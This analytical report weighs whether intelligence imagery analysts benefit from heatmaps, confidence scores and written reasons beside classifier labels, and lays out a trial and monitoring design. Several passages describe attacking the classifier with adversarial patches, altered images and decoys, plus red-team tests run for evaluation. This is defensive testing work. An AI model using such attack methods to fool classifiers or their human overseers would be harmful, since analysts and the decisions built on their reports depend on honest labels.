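Under the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), U.S. intelligence agencies should choose explainable methods "to the extent practicable", so that users, overseers and, where appropriate, the public can understand how and why a system reached an output. The framework is a guide, "not a checklist", and doesn't mention heatmaps or any other particular kind of explanation.

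Most of its questions about explainability concern the record behind an output. Staff should consider how they would respond if a reader of their report asked "How do you know this?", how they would describe the data and tools, how they assessed accuracy, and how they independently verified the result. A heatmap perhaps helps with the first of these, but not with the others. Another question is how putting an accountable person into the process may produce confirmation bias. That is a reason to find out how a heatmap affects analysts before giving it to them.

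The framework also refers to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis. It requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, describe how good their sources and methods are, and explain their uncertainty. An analyst who wrote that the heatmap confirmed the label would break the spirit of these standards by presenting one source, the classifier, as two.

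The Defense Department's AI principles, also from 2020, include "traceable", which means that the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle, called explainability and traceability. Neither prescribes a display for individual images. The Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* web page now lists the 2020 framework as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework", next to a governance framework for national security and interim guidance on foundation models, so an agency should check the current texts before buying anything.

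The pressure to show an explanation may come from the workforce instead. In *Human-On-The-Loop*, an article mostly by staff of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues warn that trust will degrade if a system cannot show why it identified something at a given level of uncertainty. They may be right, but they offer no experiment, and more trust would be a poor result if analysts also trusted wrong labels more.

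### Can she check the label?

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer. They propose this theory to explain why experiments with explanations have produced such conflicting results.

In one example, a machine reports that a maze has a path to the exit, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, she must trust the machine or solve the maze herself. If the machine highlights a path, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort. Five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

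Fok and Weld list 29 published results. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the machine together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but so did people who saw only the machine's answer and its confidence. The split looks very neat, partly because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

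Whether an explanation lets a reader check an answer depends on the task as well as the format. Suppose a model is asked where Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the encyclopedia sentence containing that fact. The reader only has to read that sentence to check the answer. If the model labels a film review positive and highlights the cheerful phrases, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may turn negative.

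A heatmap on the vehicle in the clearing is like the highlighted phrases, because the analyst still has to work out what the vehicle is. Fok and Weld accept that a heatmap can sometimes expose a bad decision, for example if a classifier diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But they give two reasons why this seldom helps. The classifier may make a mistake for a believable reason. It may also be right for a bad reason, so an analyst who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

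The tool might do better to measure the vehicle and display its length next to that of the launcher named in the label. If the launcher is twelve metres long and the vehicle nine, the analyst can reject the label in seconds. If both are twelve metres long, the vehicle may be a launcher or a decoy built to size. The highlighted path in the maze has a similar limit, which Fok and Weld call one-sided verifiability. If it crosses a wall, it is wrong, but there may still be another path.

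A reader can check the answer about Einstein in an encyclopedia because they trust the encyclopedia. The analyst can't trust the clearing in that way, since an opponent may have arranged it, so nothing the tool extracts from that one picture can distinguish a real launcher from a good decoy. The tool could still make checking easier by showing last week's image of the clearing, or a heat reading if there is one, next to the label.

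The main evidence against Fok and Weld's theory is the Milan mammography experiment, in which heatmaps seemed to halve errors even though they did not help verify the output. The experiment has the weaknesses described earlier, but a careful replication with the same result would seriously undermine the theory.

### A label, with or without a score

The simplest display is the label alone, and it is hard to improve on. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 university students ten puzzles each, which involved working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing one. The AI's answer was right for six of the ten. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probability for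 every option made no significant difference, but with only 20 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Unlike a label alone, a confidence score gives the analyst a hint about which labels to doubt, if higher scores go with more accurate labels. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers, the highest rate of any group, though the differences between groups fell just short of significance. The researchers also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the tool had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the student's own. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, against 60.5% for the students themselves. They calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so it is a benchmark, not a result from people using such a tool.

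For the clearing, this suggests also displaying the classifier's second most likely label. An analyst learns more from "launcher 55%, crane 40%" than from "launcher 55%", because she can see which alternative she should rule out. The agency could also send a second reader every label whose score is only slightly higher than the runner-up's.

Confidence scores will be least useful against an opponent, since altered images and good decoys can score highly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that a language model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in three sets of questions about deception. Those questions were text, but image classifiers could have the same problem. An agency should worry if wrong labels start to appear among the high scores, or if analysts accept labels at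 60% as readily as labels at 95%.

### One heatmap or two

In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each puzzle unaided, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either written or a heatmap made by sliding a black square across the image and recording how the score changed. After students saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

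The same could happen to an analyst. Warning signs are that the analyst grows more confident without accepting fewer wrong labels, or cites the heatmap in reports as if it were data from a second sensor.

Showing heatmaps for the two leading labels side by side might counter this by keeping the alternative in view. An untested argument by Fok and Weld suggests this could help. They argue that when a person must decide which of three exits has the shortest path, highlighting a path to the exit the machine picked hardly helps, but highlighting the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare them.

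The four-way choice between birds in HIVE suggested that heatmaps are poorly suited to comparing candidate answers. The nearest recent test used text. Xu and colleagues picked out the questions on which their model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, and on those it had got wrong the gain was 5.3 points, which was not significant. People also favored the answer listed first, even when the second was right.

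If an agency tries showing heatmaps for two labels, it should put them in random order and not mark which label the classifier ranked higher. If the two heatmaps look alike in most images, the analyst at least learns that they can't distinguish between the labels, but she could learn that once, in training.

### Similar images and matching parts

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, seeing similar training images helped people with ordinary photographs but misled them about altered photographs of dogs. Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) tried to improve on this by showing which parts of the images match, in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*.

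Their classifier first finds the 50 training images most similar to the new one. It divides the new image into a grid of 49 patches and finds the best match for each patch in each training image. For each training image, it adds up the similarity of the five best pairs. It then ranks the 50 images again by this total and takes the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five of those images, with boxes connecting the matching parts, such as beak to beak. The classifier used these matches to choose the label, whereas a Grad-CAM map is calculated separately after the network has chosen.

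About 60 laypeople per display judged whether labels for bird photographs were right, and half of the labels were wrong. The figures for similar images are calculated from the published accuracy and rejection rates.

| Shown with label and confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 90% | 59% |
| Similar images | 96% | 67% |
| Similar images with matching parts | 86% | 47% |

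Plain similar images made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that this is because the software picks images that resemble the new one whether or not the label is right. Matching parts reduced acceptance of wrong labels by twelve points and of right labels by four. If both kinds of error are equally serious, matching parts are better than the label and confidence alone when more than about 24% of labels are wrong. If accepting a wrong label is three times as serious as rejecting a right one, the threshold is about 10%.

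Much of this gain, however, comes from people being more cautious. The measure $d'$, which reflects skill at telling right labels from wrong ones, is about 1.05 with the label and confidence, 1.17 with matching parts and 1.35 with plain similar images. People shown matching parts were barely more skilled than those shown the label and confidence, but much less ready to agree with the classifier. Each group also judged a different classifier's labels on different photographs, so small differences in $d'$ are hard to interpret. Extra caution may be worth having for an agency that expects deception, but there are cheaper ways to get it than a new classifier.

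On everyday photographs, people shown only the label and confidence were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 77.2% for those shown matching parts. The matching classifier is also only slightly harder to fool. When the researchers pasted in a patch designed to make networks label images "toaster", the standard network classified 55.0% of the images correctly and the matching one 59.9%.

Matching parts come closer to letting the analyst verify a label, since she can compare launch tube with launch tube, but Fok and Weld class them among the explanations that don't allow it. In the image of the clearing, the vehicle is forty pixels long, so one seventh of it is under six pixels, or 1.7 metres on the ground, and a square of that size leaves little to compare. People also rejected right labels when a telling feature, such as a sparrow's striped belly, was hidden in the photograph. An analyst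 might do the same if an opponent threw a net over half of a real launcher. Boxes that keep landing on trees, or a rise in rejected labels for partly covered vehicles, would show that the display is doing harm.

### Written reasons

A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, can write a reason for each label. Kayser and colleagues found that these written reasons persuaded doctors to accept wrong labels when heatmaps did not. A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that this result depends on the task. The 80 students in that experiment answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, and the AI was again right on six of ten.

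| Display | Visual puzzles: right answers followed | Visual puzzles: wrong answers corrected | Logic questions: right answers followed | Logic questions: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and probabilities | 76% | 38% | 55% | 35% |
| Answer and written reason | 84% | 16% | 89% | 48% |

On the logic questions, students who saw the model's written reasons reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Showing probabilities didn't help, because the model often gave its wrong answers high probabilities. Cohen and colleagues think that written explanations suit written questions, whereas a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture. They also warn that the two experiments used different models and different kinds of explanation, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

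The result is a problem for Fok and Weld, who had classified written reasons for this type of question as unverifiable. A good written argument may let a reader check the steps against the question, so perhaps they misclassified these reasons and their theory still holds.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested written reasons for a model's predictions on 320 people. The participants used a table of facts to predict whether a student would pass or whether a person earned above a certain income. The reasons were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, and none of them changed people's accuracy. People followed the model more when they saw a neutral reason than when they saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. The extremely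 persuasive reasons slowed people down.

Reading an overhead image is closer to the visual puzzles than to the logic questions, so general prose about why the vehicle is a launcher will probably not help. But text, unlike a red patch, can contain claims the analyst can check, such as "four axles, length 12 m, tube extends past the cab." "Consistent with a mobile launcher" is too vague to check. The model may also describe what launchers usually look like instead of what is in the picture. If it mentions details that forty pixels cannot show, or if analysts start pasting its sentences into their reports, the agency should switch the feature off.

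### Making the analyst decide first

A display's effect can depend on when it appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

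Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them by carbohydrate content and flavour. Some people saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence. The others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

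| | Right ingredient found, all questions | Right ingredient found, AI wrong | AI's wrong ingredient accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| AI and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI and explanation with an obstacle | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The obstacles cut overreliance by a quarter, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy stayed the same, which implies that people with an obstacle did about five points worse when the AI was right. As with matching parts, the obstacles become worthwhile as wrong labels become more common. Even with an obstacle, people who saw a wrong suggestion did far worse than people who had no AI.

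People liked and trusted the more protective designs less, so analysts in a survey would probably ask to have the obstacle removed. Everyone who saw the AI's output also saw its explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an obstacle works equally well with only a label, which would make the heatmap unnecessary.

Other results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Reading the images first also did little to protect the Milan radiologists.

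The added time is easier to estimate than the benefit. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure decision time, but a 30-second wait on 200 images adds 100 minutes to a shift. The wait would also annoy analysts, who would soon learn to look at something else until it ended. If the analyst must commit to an answer first, she has to read every image in full, which removes much of the reason for buying the classifier.

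That reading has other uses, though. It makes her search the whole picture, which matters for camouflaged launchers that the classifier has left unmarked. The Sandia experiments suggest that people search less well once boxes are on the screen. Arthur and colleagues argue that analysts who look at less imagery will become less sensitive to signatures that are hard to detect. They support this mainly by analogy with London taxi drivers, but the worry is sensible, and an agency could address it by having analysts read a random share of images unaided.

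Asking analysts for their own answer before showing them the classifier's label also leaves a record. Cohen and colleagues asked students how sure they were of their answers before showing them the AI's. When the AI disagreed, students who had chosen the lowest confidence level switched to its answer 82% of the time, and those who had chosen the highest switched 36% of the time. If an analyst first enters "crane, not sure" and then reports a launcher, a second reader can review the change, whereas her doubt would have gone unrecorded if she had seen the label first.

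A reasonable compromise is to require an unaided answer only for the random share and wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when a label would put a launcher in a report. The classifier can sort the remaining images. If the agency keeps the heatmap, it can stay behind a button until the analyst has answered, which fits Pesapane's advice to treat it as a prompt to look again. The arrangement has failed if first answers become careless, such as when analysts type "unknown" to get to the label. The agency could log when analysts open the heatmap to see whether they use it to look for errors or only to support a label they have already accepted.

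### Heatmaps for the people who test the tool

Another option is to give heatmaps to the engineers and evaluators who test the classifier. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and they think explanations may be better suited to developing, debugging and auditing a model. The experiments with ordinary users support this, since heatmaps helped most when people were looking for a wrong cue such as snow.

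A tester is in a better position than an analyst to use heatmaps. She knows what each image contains, has no report due at the end of the shift, and can compare hundreds of maps instead of interpreting one. Suppose she runs the classifier on 400 images of known launchers and finds that in 90 of them the heatmap highlights a road junction. She can then edit out the junctions and run the classifier again. If 60 of the 90 labels change, the edits confirm that the classifier depends on roads, independently of the heatmaps. The developers can retrain it, or the agency can warn analysts that it often misses launchers away from roads. That warning is more useful to an analyst than the 400 heatmaps, because she can see whether there is a road.

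This arrangement also fits the official documents. Under the Intelligence Community's framework, overseers as well as users should understand a system, and a record of such tests would help answer "How do you know this?" better than a saliency map would.

Testers are often engineers, who may not know that a heatmap highlighting the rear of a vehicle marks the wrong part of a launcher, so experienced analysts should sit in on the tests. Heatmaps also do not reliably reveal when a classifier relies on a cue that nobody suspects, so a set of maps that show nothing suspicious does not prove that the classifier is sound.

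The strongest objection is that testers can't examine an image that an opponent hasn't made yet. If a painted tarpaulin makes the classifier label a shed "launcher", only the analysts on shift will see that image, and a heatmap highlighting the tarpaulin might explain the odd label. But the analyst can see that the label is odd without the heatmap. She needs a quick way to send the image to a specialist who can run Grad-CAM and other methods on it, compare it with earlier images of the site, and check the file for tampering. The specialist can spend an hour on this while the analyst reports the shed as a shed.

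## Testing a tool with analysts and deceptive images before it is used

Researchers have tested heatmaps on online workers and doctors, but hardly at all on imagery analysts or with decoys, so an agency considering a heatmap has to run its own trial. Defence testers have limited practice at this. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe that testing has concentrated on the technical product's performance and not on how operators work with it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" (roughly, trust that matches how reliable the system is) critical to avoiding costly rework.

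### Which conditions to compare

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a standard system for testing any AI product. They want it to let experts assess people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two as a team (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026). They also want it to run automated attacks on the AI (Peck, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, 2026).

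That comparison would not show whether the heatmap helps, because an analyst using the tool with a heatmap and an analyst using it without one both count as a team. The agency needs analysts to work in three conditions: without the classifier, with its label and confidence score (the prediction-only condition), and with the label, score and heatmap. It can measure how the classifier does alone by scoring its labels on the same images.

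The unaided condition can be smaller than the other two, since its only purpose is to test whether the labels help at all. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician judged four cases and got AI advice on three, with the unaided case chosen at random.

If the agency has enough analysts, it could add a fourth condition based on work by Xu and colleagues. They split questions into smaller parts, which people answered without seeing the model's answer. These people did not show the uneven gains of those who saw the model's two most likely answers. In this condition, an imagery analyst might count a vehicle's axles and measure it before seeing any label.

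### Building the image set

The agency has to know what each image shows from some source other than the image, such as photographs taken on the ground. It can make some of the deceptive images itself by placing an inflatable launcher and a real one in the same clearing on a training area and photographing both from its usual satellite. To get altered images, it can ask a separate team to attack the actual classifier.

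The classifier's developers should not see any of these images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled defence systems, requires an independent test set that developers never receive and shares nothing with the training data. The set has to represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual also instructs testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour.

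One analyst's images for one condition might look like this:

| Kind of image | Number | Heatmap looks plausible | Heatmap looks odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Ordinary classifier error | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoy labelled as the real thing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Altered image with a false label | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Camouflaged launcher with a harmless label | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The split between plausible and odd heatmaps is invented. The agency should measure the real split in a large sample of its own classifier's output, because if wrong labels come with odd heatmaps more often in the trial than in service, the trial will make heatmaps look more helpful than they are. Two experienced analysts who don't take part in the trial can rate the heatmaps beforehand, as Kayser's radiologists did. The trial should also include some right labels with odd heatmaps, so that the analysts don't learn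 that an odd heatmap always means an error.

Each label and its heatmap should come from the same run of the same network. Otherwise, a mismatch between the two may reveal an error, as may have happened in Milan.

The set should also include a few images of launchers that the classifier failed to mark. These images have no label for analysts to accept, so the agency has to score them separately, by how many of the launchers the analysts find.

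### What to tell the analysts, and in what order they work

Analysts in the trial should know what they would know at work: how accurate the classifier is on ordinary images, that opponents use decoys and alter images, and that a heatmap can look sensible beside a wrong label. They should not know how many of the labels are wrong, or that the agency is mainly interested in the heatmap. Benk and Miller gave participants feedback during training but not during the test. That suits this trial too, because analysts at work rarely learn immediately whether they were right.

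Analysts also need to be able to ask for another source instead of accepting or rejecting the label. When the image shows a good decoy, that may be the only sensible answer. But an analyst who asked for another source on every image would never accept a wrong label, so the agency should also count how often analysts ask when the label is right.

The test workload should resemble a normal shift. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites evidence that people in psychology experiments put accuracy before speed and seem to feel almost a moral obligation to avoid errors. Analysts who know they are being scored will probably check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

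Each analyst can work in all three conditions, with a different set of images in each. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so with 24 analysts, four would follow each order. The agency should also rotate the image sets, so that every image appears in every condition but no analyst sees it twice. At two minutes an image, each condition takes about two hours.

One drawback is that habits carry over from one session to the next. An analyst who has just seen several misleading heatmaps may be more suspicious of a label shown without one. The agency can leave a week between sessions and check whether the first sessions alone show an effect in the same direction. Separate groups would avoid the problem but would require three times as many analysts.

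### How many analysts the trial needs

Suppose the agency wants to be able to detect a rise in accepted wrong labels from 30% to 45%, as in the invented example used earlier. It wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate groups, the standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55\,]}{(0.45 - 0.30)^2} \approx 160$$

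So the trial needs 160 independent judgements of wrong labels in each condition. Judgements of right labels don't count towards this number.

Twenty judgements by the same analyst are not independent, because a trusting analyst tends to accept most labels and a suspicious one few. If the correlation between one analyst's judgements is $\rho$ and she judges $m$ wrong labels, the number needed grows by a factor of

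$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

The test needs about 460 judgements of wrong labels in each condition, which 24 analysts can provide by judging 20 each. Using a separate group for each condition would take 24 analysts per group, but 24 in total should be enough if every analyst works in every condition, because the agency can then compare each analyst's results across conditions.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and it may be much too low. In one group in the Sandia letter searches, nearly everyone either consistently checked the boxes or consistently didn't, which implies a correlation of about 0.95. At that level, 20 judgements by one analyst give little more information than one, so adding images for the same analysts would hardly help, and separate groups would need about 150 analysts each.

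A pilot gives a better estimate of how many participants a study needs than a guess does. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to data from a 57-person pilot, simulated studies of 100 to 500 participants with it, and found that 300 would give more than 80% power. An agency might manage a pilot with only eight analysts, but that would at least show whether some check the tool's outputs and others don't.

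Results can vary with the images as well as the analysts. If all 24 analysts saw the same 20 wrong labels and three of those were very persuasive, the result would depend heavily on those three. Rotating three image sets raises the number of wrong labels to 60. The sepsis trial used a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and between clinicians, and the agency should do the same for images and analysts.

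### What happens when a third of the labels are wrong

The agency has to add errors to the trial so that analysts see far more of them than they normally would. If 5% of labels were wrong, it would need 3,200 judgements in each condition to get 160 judgements of wrong labels. After allowing for the correlation between each analyst's judgements, it would need about 9,300 judgements, or nearly 400 images per analyst in each condition.

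Seeding a test with deceptive images probably makes analysts more careful than they would be in service. In the Sandia experiments, people checked a program's marks less as it became more accurate. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, participants looked for faults with the help of an AI that highlighted what it found, and they showed little sign of overreliance. The paper suggests this may have been because the AI was so often wrong.

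The 30% and 45% in a seeded trial may therefore both be too low, and the gap between the conditions may also change. If frequent errors make every analyst examine every vehicle, the heatmap has less chance to mislead anyone, so a trial may find no harm only because the analysts were on guard.

A partial check is to have the 24 analysts judge 200 more images each, 10 of them wrongly labeled. The resulting 240 judgements of wrong labels are enough to show whether acceptance jumps when errors are rare, but too few to compare the displays precisely. Total accuracy in the seeded trial doesn't carry over to service, so the agency should recompute it from the two acceptance rates and the share of wrong labels it expects.

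### Setting the decision rule beforehand

Before any analyst sees a test image, the agency should write down what result would lead it to include the heatmap in the tool. Otherwise, whoever wants the heatmap can pick the most favourable of several results afterwards.

A trial of this size can't justify including the heatmap just because it finds no significant harm. Suppose analysts accept 30% of wrong labels with or without the heatmap. To show with 80% power that the heatmap raises that figure by less than five points, the agency would need about 1,040 independent judgements per condition, or about 150 analysts in each of two separate groups. A trial with 24 analysts would usually fail to detect a real rise of five points.

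The heatmap should therefore have to earn its place. The agency might include it only if all of the following hold:

- Analysts accept significantly fewer wrong labels with the heatmap than with the label and score alone.
- They do not accept more images of any one deceptive kind with it.
- Any extra rejections of right labels, or requests for another source on them, cost less than the errors it prevents, given the expected share of wrong labels and the price the agency puts on each mistake.

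This rule will sometimes reject a heatmap that helps a little. A test with two separate groups of 24 analysts would probably detect a fall from 30% to 15% in the share of wrong labels they accept, but detecting a fall to 20% would take about 43 analysts per group. An agency can accept this error because its testers can still use the heatmap.

A separate limit should apply to the whole tool. For example, the agency might require a second source before analysts act on a "launcher" label if they accept more than 25% of decoys in the best condition. With four decoys per analyst, 24 analysts make only 96 judgements, so an observed rate of 25% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 35%. It would be safer to apply the limit to the top of that range or to include more decoys.

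Testing each kind of deceptive image separately also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The sepsis trial used Holm's method to correct for this. With three kinds of deceptive image, for all three results to be significant, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2, and the largest below 0.05.

### How trials go wrong

Some faults would make a trial useless for this decision even if its statistics were perfect:

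- The trial has no prediction-only condition, so a good classifier hides the effect of a bad heatmap.
- Students or online workers stand in for analysts. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and 45% set tasks outside the participants' expertise. The average experiment had about 309 participants, which looks more impressive than 24 analysts but tells the agency less.
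- The researchers invent the classifier's output, as in about seven of those 22 experiments. Invented errors may not fall on the images that are hard for a real classifier.
- The main result is a trust rating, or an automatic score for the heatmap. The think tank CNAS (2025) makes a similar point about military AI in general, that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.
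- The errors are too obvious. If every altered launcher becomes an "airliner", analysts will reject all the false labels in every condition.
- Everyone sees the conditions in the same order, as the Milan radiologists apparently did, so practice may account for the improvement.

Uneven exclusions across conditions are harder to spot. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a calculation that the study needed 85 people in each of four conditions, including one without AI support and one with only a label. The researchers excluded 38 people from the label-only condition but 9 from the one with the most interactive explanation, and the exclusion rate was especially high in the condition without support. After the first 400 participants, they stopped assigning people at random and placed the remaining 151 in conditions that were short of people.

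They had a sensible reason, since continuing at random would have been expensive and left the groups very unequal in size. But a condition with many exclusions may be left with more diligent people than a condition with few, and people who join later may differ from those who joined first. An agency can reduce the problem by screening analysts before assigning them and by publishing results both for everyone who started and for those who remained after exclusions.

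### Checks after the tool is in use

Analysts' habits, the classifier and the opponent will all change after the trial. The Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan, criteria for retesting after fielding, and timely detection of data drift. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that Pentagon test policies require iterative testing and continuing input from users. The department accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

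The most direct check for overreliance is to slip images with labels known to be wrong into analysts' ordinary workload. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations adopt such exercises as a standard way to manage risk, using healthcare as its example.

Airports already do something similar. Their software projects images of guns or explosives into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. The paper also investigates whether planted images, besides measuring performance, help people find rare targets.

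The planted images have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. An analyst could learn to spot the edges of a pasted launcher instead of the launcher itself. Photographs of the agency's own decoys avoid this, as long as the agency keeps adding new ones. The software must also reveal each planted image as soon as the analyst has answered, so that no planted launcher ends up in a report.

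An analyst who met two planted errors a day would see about 40 in a month. If she accepted 30% of them, that rate would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, too much to judge her on a single month. Across 24 analysts, the uncertainty would be about six points, which is small enough to detect a large rise in overreliance. The agency should decide in advance how large a rise would make it switch the heatmap off.

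The tool should also log each label, its score, the analyst's answer, how long she took, and whether she opened the heatmap. The agency has to split this log by whether the label was right, because agreement alone is a poor measure. In the invented example, analysts agreed with 84% of all labels without the heatmap and 90% with it, and a supervisor who saw only that increase might think the classifier had improved.

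For most images, nobody will know whether the label was right. Later evidence settles some cases, but mostly ones somebody already found important or suspicious. A second analyst, who sees neither the label nor the first analyst's answer, can read a random sample of the rest. This won't catch decoys that fool both analysts, so the sample should include sites the agency can check on the ground or with another sensor.
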